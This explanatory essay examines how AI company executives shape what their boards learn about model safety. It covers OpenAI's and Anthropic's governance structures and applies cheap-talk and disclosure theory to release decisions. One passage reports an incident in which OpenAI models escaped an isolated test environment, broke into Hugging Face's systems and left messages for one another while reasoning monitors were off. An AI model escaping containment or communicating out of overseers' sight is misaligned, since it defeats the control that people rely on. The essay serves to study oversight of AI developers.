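# How AI company executives can shape what their boards learn about safety

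## What AI company boards decide and who informs them

A board of directors has final authority over a company. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and are legally responsible for how the company handles risk. Most directors have other jobs, work part-time and leave detailed questions to committees. The chief executive and the other senior managers (the executives) run the business, direct the staff and keep the records.

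Part of a director's job is to check the executives, but most of what directors know about the company comes from those same executives, who write the papers for each meeting, choose which employees present them and answer the questions afterwards. Companies have long addressed this problem in their finances by having an outside auditor examine the accounts under rules that regulators enforce, but no process as well established exists for the safety of an AI model.

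What directors learn about safety matters a great deal at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their models can find and exploit flaws in software, and developers worry about models that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. Whether a model is ready for release depends on tests, logs and arguments among specialists that few directors see firsthand. This problem became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Economists have studied its general form since the early 1980s as the sender-receiver game, in which one party reports on something it knows and another acts on the report. The theory describes fairly precisely when such reports carry information. Applying it requires knowing who reports to whom, which takes some explaining at OpenAI and Anthropic.

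### OpenAI: two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business that builds and sells the models became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity after the restructuring and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights rather than its equity. These rights let it alone appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

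Many of the safety terms appear in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, who supervises charities in the state. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety practices at both organizations and can halt a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the Group's board, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who would serve only on its own board.

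Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. The second director is Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board and to the committee in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Both attend the Group's board as non-voting observers, and every other Foundation director sits on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard that appeared a year after the restructuring, lists 11 Foundation directors, so nine also direct the business. Altman is one of the nine, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, was more concerned about it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), she said that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard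 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The committee oversees release decisions, but it sees them late, after management has already assembled the case. As Stokel-Walker describes the process, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Under the memorandum, Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything that board regularly gets, plus any further material it gets on AI safety. This right to information is broad, but it covers only what somebody has already sent to the Group's board. The Group must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, research and models, and if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this lets the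 Foundation investigate for itself, but it is doubtful that it has the people to do so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to oversight of the business, and the members of Kolter's committee are part-time directors. Still, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had many times requested more data before a final review.

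### Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold the votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They are therefore allowed to weigh revenue in a safety decision, while OpenAI's directors are not.

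Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law on public benefit corporations permits directors to consider the public interest, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone who represents it. To address this, Anthropic created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect some of its directors. Under the design described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one director out of five at first and eventually a majority. They now elect four of seven. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal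 Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The founders in effect control the other three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a special share that the seven co-founders hold jointly. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of those three directors. According to Lichtenberg, each founder keeps a say in how that share votes even after giving away 98% of their stock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. The share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as letting the founders and the employees, who have a limited voting class of their own, together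 overrule the Trust, despite the trustees' majority on the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written under a pseudonym shortly before the listing, identifies who held each board seat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, held two. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had left its fourth seat vacant. At the time, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, so an executive who reports to the directors presides over them.

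The trustees are one step further from the reports, since they choose the directors who hear them. But they have a right to advance notice of certain actions, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. It is harder to establish who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about the prospectus, did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that this decision go to the board.

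The other large developers are part of bigger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta runs its AI laboratories alongside its social networks, and SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic files for IPO*. Directors of these companies also oversee businesses such as advertising or rockets, and a safety concern has to pass through more layers of management to reach them. Google DeepMind set up an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether a model should go ahead. Meta's Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over models.

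### What a board would need to know

The question "Is it safe?" includes several narrower questions, and different people know the answers. One question is about the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

| Kind of information | What a director would want to learn | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Which dangerous things the model can do, and how it behaves under pressure | Evaluation teams in the company; outside evaluators with access |
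| Incidents | What went wrong, how badly, and whether it had happened before | Engineers and security staff; sometimes the outsiders who suffered the harm |
| State of safeguards | Whether isolation, monitoring and misuse filters were switched on and worked | The teams that build and operate them |
| Breaches of the safety framework | Whether the company kept to its own published rules | Staff who apply the framework; legal and compliance staff |
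| Staff dissent | Whether people close to the work reject the official conclusion | Individual employees, present and former |

Nearly everyone in the right-hand column works for the chief executive. The main exceptions are outside evaluators, whose role is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

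These categories are less distinct than they look in a table. Safeguards change with the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use the model, and protection against misuse after public release. A director who hears that "safeguards are in place" has to ask which ones. Deciding whether a company has breached its framework also takes judgment. OpenAI had undertaken to update its framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain objected that the company had put its forthcoming model Astra at that level for cyberattacks before making the update. OpenAI had by then announced that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Depending on who described these events, a board could hear that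 the company had broken a rule or that it was correcting itself.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, gives some idea of how information about incidents travels. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the platform's systems. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events of the preceding weeks. In May, employees had noticed AI agents from separate environments leaving messages for one another but had not understood what it meant. On June 27, responders connected suspicious activity to a test in progress and advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI recognized that its own models were involved about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. The coalition could not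 establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

On this account, much of the trouble lay below the executives, among people who each knew only part of what was happening. Executives cannot tell the board what they do not know, and a theory that assumes the person reporting is well informed leaves that problem out.

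Dissent is probably the hardest information to send through management, because executives have to forward objections to their own conclusions. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote directly to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute. They also respond to rumors about their conduct, denying that they leaked to the press and saying that OpenAI never raised with them an allegation about a shared board-level memo.

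### Why executives and directors may want different things

Revenue is the most obvious reason for executives to release a model quickly. A model earns little until customers can use it, and executives answer for sales. Competition adds to the pressure, because a month's delay is expensive when a rival launches, whatever the tests show. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

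Personal wealth is another reason to expect executives' interests to differ from directors'. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a court filing that values Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These holdings are not evidence that anyone has misreported anything. Executives and directors also face different risks to their reputations. An executive who has promised a launch looks bad when it is delayed, while a director has more to fear from a disaster that the board approved with little scrutiny.

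Directors can also have commercial ties to the company they oversee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, run companies that Not For Private Gain identifies as significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation presented them as deeply experienced leaders of global institutions. Such ties may align a board more with its executives and less with the mission.

All of this can happen in good faith. An executive may sincerely believe that the company does the most good by staying ahead, and that every delay helps a less careful competitor. That executive will want to release some models that a more cautious director would hold back, even after both have read the same logs. OpenAI's legal terms add to this difference, because the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions covers directors and committee members but not the managers who prepare their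 papers.

### The vocabulary and a worked example

In a sender-receiver game, the *sender* knows more and reports to the *receiver*, who then decides. Here, the executives are the sender, and the board or one of its committees is the receiver. The *state* is the fact the receiver wants to know, such as whether a model is safe to release. The *prior* is the probability the receiver assigns to the state before the report, and the *posterior* is the probability after it. If directors think a model is 40% likely to be unsafe, and still think so after a two-hour presentation, they have learned nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

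*Bias* is the gap between what the sender and the receiver would each want done if both knew the facts, so it differs from a disagreement about what the facts are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. (Christiano added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.) An executive who thinks the risk is smaller has a different prior, and good enough evidence would bring the two into agreement. Evidence would not remove a bias, because the two would still want different things done after agreeing on the facts.

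An *equilibrium* is a pattern of reporting and responding in which neither the executives nor the directors would gain by changing their own behavior alone. The directors read the reports correctly, given how the executives write them, and the executives have no reason to write them differently, given how the directors respond. The idea matters because directors learn from the words "this model is safe" only to the extent that the executives would have described an unsafe model differently, and the directors have to judge whether they would have.

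A small example makes these terms definite. A board must decide whether to release a model that is either safe or unsafe. The executive knows which, and the board does not. The numbers stand for how good or bad each outcome is for each party:

| | Release, model safe | Release, model unsafe | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Executive | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the board thinks the model is unsafe with probability *p*, releasing it gives the board an average payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−4) = 1 − 5*p*. Holding it back gives 0, so the board approves only if *p* is at most 20%. Both the board and the executive want to release a safe model, but the executive, who gains 1 from any release, is biased toward releasing an unsafe one too.

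In the example's first case, the board considers a high-risk model with a 40% prior probability of being unsafe, which is above the board's 20% line. In the second, it considers a routine model with a prior of 10%, which is below that line.

This is a simplified picture. Real executives care about harm and are often unsure of the state themselves, and it is unclear whether every board gets to vote on a release. The loss of 4 is a placeholder. Directors who feared a catastrophe would set it far higher, which would lower their approval line.

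If the board could see for itself whether a model was safe, it would release every safe model, for a gain of 1, and hold back every unsafe one, for a gain of 0. Its average gain would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 with the high-risk model and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 with the routine model. No report can give the board a higher average gain than these.

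## Reports the board cannot check: cheap talk

Suppose the executive in the release example gives the board only a statement. The directors have no test log to inspect and nobody else to ask, and the executive will face no penalty if the statement turns out to be false. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it, the receiver cannot check it, and it matters only if it changes the receiver's decision. Even an honest executive's careful summary is cheap talk if the directors cannot tell it from a dishonest one.

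### Why the word "safe" can carry no information

The executive in the example gains 1 from any release, whether or not the model is safe. Suppose the board will release a model if the executive says "safe" and hold it back if the executive says "unsafe". An executive with an unsafe model will then say "safe" to get it released. The directors expect this, so hearing "safe" does not change their estimate of the probability that the model is safe.

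Giving the executive more phrases to choose from does not help the board. If "safe, with minor reservations" gave a model a better chance of release than "safe", every executive would switch to it. In equilibrium, every phrase the executive is willing to use must lead to the same chance of release, and the board does no better than if it had relied only on its prior beliefs.

Releasing the high-risk model, which has a 40% chance of being unsafe, would give the board an average of 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, so the board never releases it. Releasing the routine model gives the board an average of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the board always releases it, even in the 10% of cases where it is unsafe. The table compares these average gains with what each side would get if the board could believe the executive.

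| | Board, cheap talk | Board, believable reports | Executive, cheap talk | Executive, believable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk model | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Routine model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the high-risk model, the executive loses as much as the board does. Six times in ten the model is safe and both would like to release it, but the executive can't credibly say it is safe, because an executive with an unsafe model would say the same thing. Before seeing the test results, this executive would give up anything less than 0.6 to be believable, for example by paying for an outside audit.

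In the routine model, the executive has the opposite incentive. The board already approves everything, and believable reports would lower the executive's average from 1 to 0.9 by stopping the unsafe releases. So executives have a selfish reason to want their reports checked when the board is suspicious, and to resist checks when it is inclined to approve.

Talk fails in this example because the executive wants a release in every state, while the board wants to hold an unsafe model back. A difference in how strongly they feel would not be enough to make it fail. Suppose releasing an unsafe model gave the executive −0.5. The board would still care far more about the harm, since it loses 4, but both would want to hold the model back. The executive would then have no reason to lie, and the board could take the report at face value.

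Even people who want the same thing can fall into a habit of uninformative talk. A fall 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an adviser who recommends an interest rate cut whether the economy is good or bad. The decision-maker is right to ignore advice that never changes, and an adviser who is ignored loses nothing by repeating it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. A board could fall into it without any bad faith. If directors skim the safety pages of their papers, managers have little reason to write anything there but boilerplate, which is not worth reading closely.

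### When the question has degrees

Many release decisions involve more options than yes or no. A company can offer a model to a few vetted customers, or to the public with some abilities switched off. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes a game that fits such decisions better, and most later work on cheap talk builds on it.

Let the state *t* be how widely the board would release the model if it knew all the facts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (to everyone, without restrictions). A dangerous model has a *t* near 0. The executive knows *t*, while the board knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After hearing the executive's report, the board chooses a release level *a*. In the standard version of the game, the board's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the executive's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is the bias. The executive therefore wants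 a release wider by *b* than the board would choose if it knew *t*, and both sides know this.

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here either. If *b* is 0.05 and the board takes reports at face value, an executive whose model is at 0.50 will report 0.55 and get exactly the release level they want. The board could correct for this by subtracting 0.05, but then the executive would add 0.10.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium, the range of states divides into intervals, and the executive in effect reveals only which interval the state is in. One condition determines the lengths of the intervals.

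Take two neighboring intervals that meet at the point *t*, the lower one of length *L* and the upper one of length *M*. A board that hears the lower report knows only that the state is somewhere in that interval, so its best choice is the midpoint, *t* − *L*/2. After the upper report it chooses *t* + *M*/2. An executive whose model is exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two reports. (If this executive preferred the upper report, so would executives with slightly more dangerous models, and the boundary would not hold.) Since the executive's ideal release level is *t* + *b*, indifference requires that level to be halfway between the board's two choices:

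*t* + *b* = ½ [(*t* − *L*/2) + (*t* + *M*/2)] = *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4

This gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

With *b* = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last, and at most three fit. If the first has length *L*, then *L* + (*L* + 0.2) + (*L* + 0.4) = 1, which gives *L* ≈ 0.133. A fourth interval would not fit because the added lengths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

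| Report | States it covers | Release level the board chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middling | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Reassuring | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The reassuring report covers a range of possibilities four times as wide as the alarming one. A director can learn fairly precisely how bad things are from the alarming report, but after a reassuring one, the model could be fit for everyone or could deserve less than half that exposure.

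This lopsidedness keeps the lower reports honest. For example, an executive whose model is at 0.40 would like a release level of 0.45. The middling report leads the board to choose 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and the reassuring report leads it to choose 0.733, which is 0.283 too high, so the executive settles for the middling one. Exaggeration is unattractive because the top interval is so wide that the board would overshoot.

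The restraint works only on an executive who thinks a release can go too far. The executive in the yes-or-no example never thinks so, and so no report in that example is believable. Executives will nearly always be more eager than their board, but that may matter less to the board than whether some level of exposure would worry the executives too.

A report that is "vague" in this sense may still have exact wording, because the term describes how much the board can infer. Blume, Lai and Lim make this point in a 2017 survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*. Every sender in the top interval could announce that the state is 1. In a board paper, that would be a confident claim of complete safety, made whenever the state is 0.467 or higher. Directors who know the equilibrium would discount the claim correctly, but they could not tell where in that range the state lies.

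As the bias grows, the most informative equilibrium gets coarser:

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Board's average loss, as a share of its loss with no report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

So reports can still be useful when the disagreement is modest, but at a bias of 0.25 the executive might as well not report. The executive is also worse off when detail is lost. With a bias of 0.05, the executive's average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the board knew the state exactly. As with the high-risk model, the executive would be better off being unable to lie.

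The table shows the best case. Less informative equilibria also exist, including babbling, although Blume and colleagues note that in this version of the game both sides would prefer the most informative one if they could choose before learning the state. The calculation also assumes that the board knows the size of the bias. Directors who do not know what their executives stand to gain from a launch cannot tell how far to discount a reassuring report, so they have good reason to ask about bonuses and outside holdings before asking about the model.

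### Making false reports costly

Real executives usually bear some cost when they misreport. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game and made it rise with the size of the lie. The cost can come from a later audit that exposes the lie and leads to a penalty, from the work of falsifying records, or from a dislike of lying.

In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates despite the cost. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so a sender who told the literal truth would look worse than they are. Senders with bad news exaggerate by amounts that reveal their exact position. Those with the best news all report at the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate, so the most reassuring reports are the hardest to tell apart. When the cost of lying is very high, reports come close to the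 truth. When it is close to zero, most senders report at the top and the language becomes extremely inflated.

In the release example, a small penalty for lying does not help the board. Suppose the executive loses *c* by calling an unsafe model safe. If *c* is greater than 1, the penalty exceeds what the release is worth to the executive, so the executive tells the truth and the board gets its full 0.6 or 0.9. If *c* is less than 1, the executive still gains by lying about the routine model, so it goes out exactly as before. In the high-risk case, the executive lies about three in eight unsafe models, so a report of "safe" lowers the board's estimate of danger from 40% to exactly its approval line of 20%. The board then approves some of the time, but a release at that line is worth nothing to it on average, so the whole benefit goes to executives with safe models.

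The less likely a lie is to be exposed, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the value of the release. Some lies about safety may never be exposed, since a dangerous model can go a long time without causing visible harm. When harm occurs, the executive can say that the tests were misleading, and this will often be true. A board that punishes every wrong report will also punish honest mistakes, and managers will respond by committing to as little as possible in their reports.

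Repeated dealings also give an executive a reason to be honest. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists reputation among the things that can bind a sender to honest reporting. Suppose the board considers a new high-risk model at regular intervals, learns after each release whether the model was safe, and never again believes an executive who has lied. Suppose also that the executive values each future round at 90% of the one before it. Being trusted brings the executive 0.6 a round on average, so future trust is worth 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5.4. Lying about an unsafe model would gain the executive 1 now but lose 5.4 in future trust, so the executive does better by telling the truth.

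The same arithmetic shows when reputation stops deterring lies. If one release is worth 6 to the executive, lying about it gains more than the board's trust is worth in ordinary business. Impatience has a similar effect. An executive who values each round at only 60% of the one before it values future trust at 0.9, which is less than the gain from a single ordinary lie. Someone who expects to leave soon, or who thinks the next model will decide which company leads the industry, might reason this way. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's warning to investors about losing to its rivals describes stakes of roughly this kind. This suggests that reputation is weakest for the releases that matter most, though it isn't evidence that anyone has misled a board.

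A long record of accurate reports is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. An executive who would lie only about the most important model would still report truthfully on the minor ones, and so build the same record as an executive who would never lie.

With routine models, the board can't deter false reports, even at the start, by threatening to stop believing them. A board that ignored the reports would go back to approving everything, which the executive prefers. The board needs some other penalty, such as dismissal, and has to be willing to use it.

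### What people and language models do in experiments

The theory assumes that both sides reason through the game and care only about their own payoffs. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested it on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a message about it to the receiver. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a bias *d*. Everyone knew the payoffs, and no two people played together more than once, so reputation could not affect their choices.

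The researchers measured information by correlation, which is 1 when two things move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias *d* | True number and message: predicted | Observed | True number and receiver's choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
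| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Less information got through as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than the theory predicts. At a bias of 4, where messages should carry no information in equilibrium, they were still clearly informative, especially the rare low ones. Senders reported a 1 in only 31 of 580 rounds, and in 61% of those cases the true number was 1. They reported a 9 in 332 rounds, and the true number in those rounds averaged just under 6.

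The more honest messages did not reliably help receivers, who are in the board's position. At the two middle levels of bias, receivers' choices tracked the truth slightly less well than in equilibrium. At the largest bias, receivers trusted the messages too much. They answered a 9 with an average choice of 6.6, which was higher than the evidence justified. They earned 65.8 points a round, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

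Cai and Wang found that some participants always told the truth and some always believed what they heard, while others thought one or more steps further ahead. Participants did not clearly move toward equilibrium over 31 rounds of practice. Making the sender's information unreliable one time in ten had no noticeable effect, which counts against the idea that receivers were simply deferring to an expert.

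Later experiments have found much the same. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) summarizes 25 years of experiments in which senders convey less information as their interests diverge from the receivers', but with little sign of the intervals the theory predicts. Senders tend to exaggerate naively by adding something to the true number. That behavior is not an equilibrium, and it allows receivers to infer more about the number than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found that Taiwanese participants were also more honest than the theory predicts, though play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible states. This suggests that some of the honesty comes from the game's difficulty. Executives may well behave more as the theory predicts, because they have more practice than students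 at presenting to a skeptical audience, have staff to help them, and have far more at stake than the students' $10 to $32.

Language models also revealed more than the theory predicts when Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight of them in the sender's role. Each model received the exact state, the bias and the payoff rules, and wrote one message. On a scale where 0 means that the messages reveal nothing and 1 means that they reveal the state to within a twentieth of its range, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.18 at a bias of 0.12. The models scored 0.96 and 0.82, or 1.8 and 4.5 times as much. (These scores leave out one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which too often ignored the required format.)

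The models typically stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who understands this can subtract the bias and recover the true value. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. Inability does not fully explain this behavior. When told the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and the other three reasoning models did so in 20% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

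But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from each model's messages what its numbers really meant. A sender with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 on average against such a receiver if it reveals everything, and about 0.050 if it plays the equilibrium. The experiment therefore does not show what the same models would do where vagueness helps them.

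The result is even harder to apply to executives. The statistical receiver learned how a sender exaggerates from up to 200 messages for each combination of model, bias and instructions, each matched to the true state. A board hears a few release reports a year and may never find out how dangerous the models it approved were.

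## Withholding evidence: when silence gives bad news away and when it does not

A board that cannot tell how far to discount its executives' words can ask them for hard evidence, meaning material that its holder can withhold but not fake, such as a signed log of a safety test. Such evidence can back only specific claims. As Grossman (1981) points out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a doctor can prove which medical school they attended, but nobody can check a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Similarly, an executive can prove that a model broke out of its test environment in 3 attempts out of 200, but not that it is "safe".

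Suppose the executive in the release example has a conclusive test log. They can no longer lie about the result, so they can only choose whether to show the log. Economists call this a game of verifiable disclosure.

### Why silence can give bad news away

The high-risk model has a 40% chance of being unsafe. If the board knows that the log exists, an executive with a safe model will show it and get the release. Only an executive with an unsafe model has a reason to hold the log back, so the board treats a missing log as a failed test and refuses the release. The board's average gain is 0.6, as high as if it had run the test itself, compared with 0 when it had only the executive's word.

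With more than two possible results, the argument takes several steps. Suppose the evidence supports some release level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the executive always wants a wider release. If the directors respond to silence by choosing the average level, 0.5, every executive whose evidence supports more than 0.5 will show it. Silence then comes only from the lower half, so the directors respond to it with that half's average, 0.25, and executives whose evidence supports more than 0.25 will show it too. The average among those still silent falls to 0.125, and the steps repeat until only an executive with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from disclosure. This *unravelling* argument works however biased the executive is, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's game a large enough bias made reports worthless.

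Grossman uses a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples to show how silence gives bad news away. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. If the seller guarantees at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a seller who has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again. Even this seller ends up disclosing the true number, though the only law is one against lying.

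Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can be vague but cannot lie. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed it by much. By the same reasoning, directors who hear only that a model is below their safety framework's "critical" level should assume the model is just below that level.

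Both proofs rest on conditions that may not hold for a board. The receiver has to know the evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The sender has to be able to show the evidence without much expense or other burden. The receiver also has to be skeptical of silence and act on that skepticism.

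The sender must also gain something by revealing good news, an assumption that "fails in many settings" according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024). It fails for the routine model, which has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The board approves that model even without results, so an executive with a good result gains nothing by showing it. If no executive shows results, silence leaves the board's estimate of the risk at 10% and the board approves every model, for an average gain of 0.5. In another equilibrium, the board rejects any model that arrives without results, so executives with safe models supply them and the board's average gain is 0.9. The theory does not guarantee that a board will end up in this better equilibrium.

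Silence is also hard to interpret when directors do not know which conclusion the executive wants them to reach. An executive who wants a bigger budget for cyber defense may be glad to show that a model is good at hacking, while one who wants an early launch may be reluctant to show it.

### When the board does not know whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. Dye's explanation was that investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one can pass for a manager who has none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and showed that managers disclose more as investors become more certain that managers have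 information.

The routine model shows how this works. Let *q* be the probability that a conclusive test result exists, and suppose that executives show good results and hide bad ones. The board then hears nothing about any unsafe model (10% of all models), whether or not anyone tested it. It also hears nothing about safe models that have no result, which are 90% × (1 − *q*) of the total. The probability that a model is unsafe, given silence, is therefore

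0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − *q*))

This stays within the board's 20% limit until *q* exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

| Probability that a result exists | Chance that a model is unsafe, after silence | Board's response to silence | Board's average gain | Executive's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Release | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 13% | Release | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 18% | Release | 0.50 | 1.00 |
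| 60% | 22% | Hold back | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 36% | Hold back | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 100% | Hold back | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When *q* is below 5/9, hiding bad results works every time, and the board does no better than it did with cheap talk. When *q* is above 5/9, the board blocks the release if the executive stays silent, so the executive has to show results to get approval. The executive's average gain falls by half as *q* rises past 5/9. An executive can therefore gain a great deal by keeping the board unsure whether tests take place, such as by never giving it a testing schedule.

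A board that refuses models presented without safety results will also turn away safe ones. When results exist 60% of the time, 46 of every 100 routine models reach the board without one, and 36 of those 46 are safe. Executives will complain, usually correctly, that the board is delaying safe models.

With the high-risk model, the board's estimate never falls below 40% when executives stay silent, so the board refuses regardless of *q*. Executives always show good results, and they want results to exist.

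When release has degrees, the worst results stay hidden longest. Suppose again that every release level from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the executive always wants a wider release. The executive hides every result below some cutoff *x*. At the cutoff, showing and hiding must lead to the same release level, so *x* has to equal the average level behind silence:

*x* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q* × *x* × *x*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *x*]

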